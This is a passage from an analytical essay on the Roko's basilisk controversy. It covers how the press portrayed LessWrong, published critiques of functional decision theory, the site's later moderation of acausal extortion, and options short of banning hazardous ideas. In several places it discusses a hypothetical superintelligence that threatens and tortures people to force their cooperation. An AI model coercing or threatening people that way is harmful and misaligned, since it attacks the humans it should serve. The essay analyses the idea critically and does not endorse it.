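The inference about the whole community was based on one man's decision. Auerbach went further in *Slate*, quoting a friend who called belief in the basilisk a "referendum on autism".

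Some readers thought Bensinger was too easy on LessWrong. One agreed that critics were wrong to mock the site for believing in the basilisk, but said they would have been right to mock it for finding the basilisk plausible. Bensinger replied that he would be very surprised if Yudkowsky gave even a 5% chance to a realistic quick fix that would make Roko's argument work on humans. The reader guessed that Yudkowsky gave about 10% to there being some version that worked. The two guesses are about slightly different claims, and neither man was reporting what Yudkowsky had told him. But even a 10% estimate would be far from the panic that *Slate* described.

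The underlying disagreement was about how to act on a small chance of something terrible. A defender of the ban said that German nuclear power stations train their office workers to avoid paper cuts, which looks ridiculous to outsiders but helps maintain a culture of safety. His opponent answered that programmers who care about safety get other people to look at their code. The defender replied that a public discussion was more like running untested code on a critical system than like showing it to someone. That is true only if just thinking the idea through can harm people, which was the original question.

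Bensinger also worried about the reputation of decision theory. A *Slate* reader who had never heard of Newcomb's problem might conclude that only the users of one odd website took it seriously. He compared this to an attack on string theory that leaves readers thinking it is discussed by hobbyists on a forum and not by physicists.

Critics on LessWrong warned in 2010 that the ban could damage SIAI's reputation. The one who argued with Yudkowsky thought it made the study of Friendly AI look like a joke and its leading scholar ridiculous, and would make it harder to interest academics outside SIAI. Another argued that SIAI needed money and attention that outsiders control and many cranks also want, so it had to set itself apart by explaining its behaviour step by step, but it was refusing to explain the ban at all. These were predictions, and nobody has counted the donors or researchers who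 stayed away.

### Weirdness points

People often cite the episode in a wider argument about how many strange ideas a group can promote before others stop taking it seriously. Peter Hurford, a writer in the effective altruism movement, argued that people have a limited stock of "weirdness points". Winning someone over to just one of veganism, anarchism or mind-body dualism is hard, and a person who argues for all three will probably just seem prone to odd beliefs. The basilisk combines superintelligent AI, acausal trade and CEV, so on this view few topics could have hurt LessWrong's reputation more.

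Ozy Frantz replied that looking weird can attract people who are open to new ideas. Someone who builds credibility by sounding conventional for years, and then uses it to passionately defend insects, may find that the audience only wants the old, normal person back. Katja Grace thought the effect of looking weird depended on what a group wants and whom it needs. The basilisk might put off a conventional computer scientist but attract someone who likes unorthodox theories, and AI safety research could benefit from both people.

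A little evidence suggests that the controversy attracted people to LessWrong. One reader thanked Roko for his post because the fuss over it had led them there. But people who found the site absurd had no reason to come back and say so, so the comments there make the basilisk look like better publicity than it was. Another commenter thought that many people now knew about Roko's basilisk but had never heard of LessWrong. If so, much of the publicity didn't bring people to the site.

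*Spend Writing Weirdness Points Well*, an essay on Gwern's website, suggests that presentation matters as much as subject. People tend to distrust the very unfamiliar and get bored by the very familiar, so the essay recommends presenting the strangest ideas in the driest form and saving parables and jokes for settled science. Its example is Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who write about many of the same ideas. Nobody has put on off-Broadway plays mocking Bostrom or made him a billionaire's sinister tool in a novel. He writes like an academic and has had the prestige of Oxford behind him.

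The comparison is suggestive, but the two men differ in many other ways, and the essay acknowledges that it has few examples from Yudkowsky's fiction. Bostrom's reputation also never suffered from a comment written in capital letters. If the essay is right, Yudkowsky's reply to Roko was close to the worst possible presentation, since both the idea and the form were frightening and unfamiliar to readers. If scholars could take AI risk seriously when Bostrom wrote about it, the ban did less harm to the field than to LessWrong and Yudkowsky.

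### Later portrayals

People were still telling the story long after Yudkowsky stopped enforcing the ban. A commenter under Bensinger's article announced that a play about the basilisk was running in Washington. The anthropologist Beth Singler has compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and studied it as a form of implicit religion. Her account is a more careful version of the view RationalWiki's editors had taken.

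LessWrong can be known for the basilisk without being judged by it. A playwright may be interested only in the vengeful machine, and a scholar of religion has good reason to study an idea that frightened people, even if few of them believed it. Accounts are unfair when they treat the deletion as evidence of what LessWrong's members believed. It is fair to criticise Yudkowsky's judgement as a moderator over the episode, as he has done himself. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* uses more relevant evidence for deciding how far to trust him about AI, because it looks at his past predictions about technology and whether they came true.

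## What rules lie between a ban and unrestricted discussion?

LessWrong had dropped its ban by October 2015, but it didn't return to treating acausal blackmail like any other subject. Established members can write about it, though their posts may be voted down, while newcomers need a moderator's approval first. Researchers, meanwhile, have kept publishing work on the underlying theory.

### What researchers publish

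Yudkowsky's 2010 paper on TDT and the 2017 paper on functional decision theory (FDT) are both free to read. "Cheating Death in Damascus", by the philosopher Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, brought FDT to a leading philosophy journal in 2020. In the case it is named after, Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. Death has already predicted where the man will be, and the man can stay or pay to travel to Aleppo. If a follower of CDT decides to stay, he expects Death to be in Damascus and wants to leave. Once he decides to leave, he expects Death to be in Aleppo and wants to stay. A follower of FDT reasons that Death will be wherever he goes, so he stays in Damascus and avoids paying for the trip.

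Philosophers have also criticised the theory in public. Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed the 2017 paper for a journal, posted his objections on his blog in 2018 under the title "On Functional Decision Theory". One objection concerns a man who is already being blackmailed. Paying would hurt him less than exposure, but under FDT he should refuse, because people who are known to refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant because the man can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

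William MacAskill posted "A Critique of Functional Decision Theory" on LessWrong itself in 2019. In his main example, an agent must take one of two boxes, and the right-hand box costs $100. A predictor who almost never errs puts a bomb in the left-hand box if she expects the agent to take the right-hand one. She has left a note saying that she expected this and put the bomb there. Functional decision theory still recommends the left-hand box, because agents who would take it nearly always find no bomb and save $100. MacAskill thinks it is absurd to burn to death for this reason.

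Schwarz's objection concerns whether an agent should refuse a threat it already faces, so a rule against discussing blackmail would have kept some of the best criticism of the theory off the site.

Work on cooperation and conflict between distant or artificial agents is public too. In 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks), published Jesse Clifton's research agenda "Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence", which covers threats and has a section on acausal reasoning. LessWrong's page on acausal trade lists eight posts by Stuart Armstrong from May and June 2017, a 2023 technical report by Johannes Treutlein on modelling evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), and a 2024 explainer on ECL. It also lists a July 2011 post, from a year into the ban, about acausal trade in the AI-box experiment.

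No group appears to have said publicly that it is withholding work on acausal topics because the work is dangerous. MIRI said its secrecy was meant to avoid speeding up AI, and it published its decision theory anyway. ECL's defenders have mentioned an unpublished argument against their own view, but they didn't call it hazardous. The clearest stated case of withholding is Yudkowsky's 2014 remark that he was keeping some further obstacles to the basilisk to himself. A group could also be withholding work without saying so.

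### What replaced the ban

LessWrong's team reviews every new user's first post or comment before it appears. In spring 2023, as many newcomers arrived to talk about AI, the team began rejecting many more of these submissions. One moderator then listed topics that would get much more scrutiny in first posts. The list included Roko's basilisk and acausal extortion, along with quantum immortality, opinions about AI, and requests for help with depression or mysterious illnesses. The moderator presented it as current guesses about how to handle difficult cases, so it was less formal than the old ban.

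The moderator acknowledged that there was room for new contributions on acausal extortion, but said that in practice the subject seemed to attract people looking for something to be anxious about. The list doesn't mention superintelligences acquiring a motive for blackmail, so only distress remains of Yudkowsky's two reasons for the ban. That nearly reverses the site's earlier written rules on deletion, whose entry on information hazards specifically excluded mental health reasons. While the ban was still in force, a commenter under *meta deletion policy*, a discussion of those rules, pointed out that they didn't cover the basilisk at all.

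The moderators also keep rejected posts and comments public. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that they usually attach a reason, and that anyone can complain to the team, in the monthly open thread or in a post of their own. The standard reasons it lists include muddled thinking, ignoring earlier discussion and gratuitous offensiveness, but not danger to the reader. When somebody asked whether one sexual comment was too unpleasant even for the rejected section, the moderators were inclined to leave it there, partly because sorting such cases would take time. They would be unlikely to keep this archive public if they believed that reading an idea could be harmful.

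LessWrong now keeps a public log of deleted comments, which makes its moderation much easier to check than Yudkowsky's unannounced deletions in 2010, though the log isn't very informative. In a snapshot from the summer of 2024, seven of the ten most recent deletions had no reason listed, and two of the other three were marked only as deleted by the author. The moderators have said that authors always keep access to their deleted work, and that in most cases they could "unlist" a post, so that people with a link can keep discussing it but nobody comes across it by accident.

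After a user's first submission, the main control is voting. A question from November 2022, "Is acausal extortion possible?", has a score of −20 and 34 comments but hasn't been removed. Horosphere's 2026 defence of the basilisk is also still up. People on LessWrong still argue at length about moderation, but the arguments are about users rather than forbidden ideas. Recent disputes in *LW Moderation*, LessWrong's list of posts about how the site is run, include a complaint about the number of bans in 2024 and a 50-minute essay from May 2026 on the banning of a single member.

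Unlike voting, review before publication can prevent a good post from appearing at all. *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023) describes moderation as a series of accept-or-reject decisions, in which a stricter standard lets in fewer bad posts but turns away more good ones. Suppose newcomers submit 100 posts about acausal extortion and five contain something new. A strict moderator who rejects 95% of the poor posts and 40% of the good ones publishes about five poor posts and three good ones. A lenient moderator who rejects 70% and 10% respectively publishes about 28 poor posts and four or five good ones. These numbers are invented, but if they are roughly right, strictness seems worthwhile for a subject that mostly attracts worried people repeating each other's questions. One user objected to the general policy, arguing that newcomers often know things the regulars don't,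 and that explaining a familiar idea to an outsider is a good way to find flaws in it.

### What an author can do before posting

Several other rules are milder than a ban, and most of them were available in 2010.

| Rule | Who has to act | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a few readers | The author, before posting | One person's misjudgement reaching everybody |
| Leaving out detailed threats | The author, while writing | Material that mainly frightens people |
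| Content warning | The author, when posting | Vulnerable people reading by accident |
| Private request to withdraw | The site's owner, very quickly | Further spread, and the publicity of a deletion |
| No response | Everyone who has noticed | Drawing attention to the idea |
| One standard answer | Anyone who can explain | Endless debates with worried newcomers |

What each would have done to Roko's post is guesswork, but some guesses are better than others.

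Review before publication is the natural remedy for the unilateralist's curse, and it would probably have stopped Roko's post. Roko knew Shulman, who thought most people were better off not learning the idea, and Roko could easily have written to Yudkowsky. Both would probably have asked him not to publish, and judging by what he said in December, he would probably have agreed. But LessWrong's present system wouldn't have stopped the post, because it checks only first submissions and Roko was a regular contributor.

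In the discussion under his 2015 article, Bensinger argued that an author in Roko's position should start in private whether or not the idea is dangerous, because a dangerous idea obviously belongs there and a harmless one is a transparently bad argument that isn't important to discuss. This seems to dismiss bad arguments too quickly. A bad argument can expose a gap in a good theory, and nobody had proved that TDT agents would refuse blackmail. Private review also fails if the author chooses readers who already agree, or if a reviewer can delay publication indefinitely.

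One LessWrong commenter suggested borrowing a procedure from computer security, where people who find a flaw in software report it privately and wait before publishing. Someone who found a hazardous idea would notify the relevant authority and wait for permission to publish, with an optional limit on the delay. The commenter supposed that the authority for a pandemic would be the Centers for Disease Control, but had no idea which American agency was responsible for AI and guessed the National Security Agency. The procedure suits acausal blackmail even less well, because a software company can use the delay to fix the flaw, but no comparable fix would protect people who might read about the idea. At most, a delay would give somebody time to find a mistake in the argument.

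Authors can also discuss the theory and leave out the threat. Bensinger thought Roko should have made his case against CEV in this simpler, impersonal form. A critic replied that this loses what was unsettling about the post, which is that the AI will torture the reader. Another user argued that the personal threat adds nothing to the argument, because an outcome can be dreadful for the reader without showing that the ethics behind it is wrong. Not wanting to be tortured is at most a reason to oppose building the machine, and the impersonal version provides that reason too.

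If Roko had written the impersonal version, the basilisk would probably never have got its name. He would also have had fewer readers, since the complaint that utilitarians do terrible things for good ends is very old. Nesov's post on blackmail shows that the impersonal approach can produce useful work. It is less suitable for testing whether a particular threat succeeds, which requires saying who threatens whom with what. A reader who knows the theory can also work out the missing details.

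A commenter under *meta deletion policy* quoted an account of children who fell ill after watching a flashing sequence on television. Several stations replayed the sequence in their coverage, and more children fell ill. The account argued that mass hysteria explained most of the cases. Whatever the cause, the stations could have reported the story without showing the flashing, and journalists could likewise have covered LessWrong's ban without directing the threat at their readers.

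Content warnings have the advantage of leaving the decision to the reader, but a useful warning has to describe the danger. "This post may cause anxiety" is easy to ignore, while "Reading this may get you tortured" gives away the frightening part of the post. A 2023 meta-analysis by Victoria Bridgland and colleagues found that trigger warnings on other kinds of distressing material made people more anxious beforehand, didn't reduce distress afterwards, and had little effect on whether people avoided the material. Those studies didn't involve arguments that supposedly endanger whoever understands them, which might make people more curious. A warning on Roko's post would probably have kept away a few people who knew they were prone to this sort of worry and attracted others.

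### What others can do afterwards

Privately asking the author to withdraw the post, as Yudkowsky later wished he had done, would probably have been the most effective response once it was up, if he had asked before many people copied or discussed it. Some commenters would have wondered where the thread had gone, but an author taking down his own post attracts much less attention than a moderator shouting in capitals. Unlisting the post might have worked nearly as well.

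The method depends on the author's goodwill and leaves no public record. An owner who often makes such requests without giving reasons could use them to remove criticism without readers knowing. A site would do better to tell authors in advance where to take a worrying idea. LessWrong seems to have had no well-known guidance of this kind. In 2015 a reader vaguely remembered an FAQ for people who think they have a dangerous idea, and the best anyone could suggest was an essay on the virtue of silence.

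Bostrom's advice that the best response is often no response goes further, since it means not even asking. His 2011 paper on information hazards treats the hazards as real, but he thinks the benefits of information often outweigh its risks, that ignorance has its own dangers, and that people can reduce a risk in ways other than suppressing information. Suppression in 2010 had the opposite effect from the one Yudkowsky wanted, and the EA Forum's *Information hazard* says the right policy depends partly on what suppression would achieve and partly on moral views, such as whether knowledge is good in itself.

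If Yudkowsky had ignored the post, the other commenters would still have rejected Roko's argument, and the thread would probably have moved down the page within a week or two. The person at SIAI would still have had nightmares, and a few readers might have had them too. But silence works badly once someone else is giving their own account of events. After RationalWiki became the main source, LessWrong's silence only left RationalWiki's account uncorrected.

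The last rule is to write one good answer and send everybody to it. Moderators then don't have to repeat the same debate every month, and a worried newcomer can read the answer and stop there. LessWrong's closest thing to such an answer is Raemon's *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. Soon after posting it, Raemon thought its low score suggested something was wrong with it, and doubted whether to link it for new users. It later reached 43 points, compared with 195 for Critch's essay, which the 2023 moderation list recommends to people preoccupied with acausal trade. No explanation will satisfy somebody caught in the anxiety loop, and Horosphere's post, which links to Raemon's, shows that a standard answer also gives a determined reader something to argue against.

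In July 2010, a standard answer would have been a calm reply from Yudkowsky under Roko's post, giving the objections he gave on Reddit four years later. The reply probably wouldn't have reduced the number of people who read the post, but it would have made it very hard for anyone to report that he believed Roko's argument.

Publishing an answer to the idea breaks any silence about it, because the answer also reaches people who hadn't heard of the idea. Suppose an answer calms one in three of those who are already worried, and one in a hundred of those who first learn of the idea from it become worried. If it reaches 2,000 new readers, it frightens 20 of them. It calms at most one person if only one was already worried, but 100 if 300 were. Roko had mentioned one frightened person in July 2010, so a private request, or failing that silence, was probably the better choice then. Once *Slate*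 and xkcd had told the story to a much larger audience, most of the people who would look for an answer already knew about the idea.
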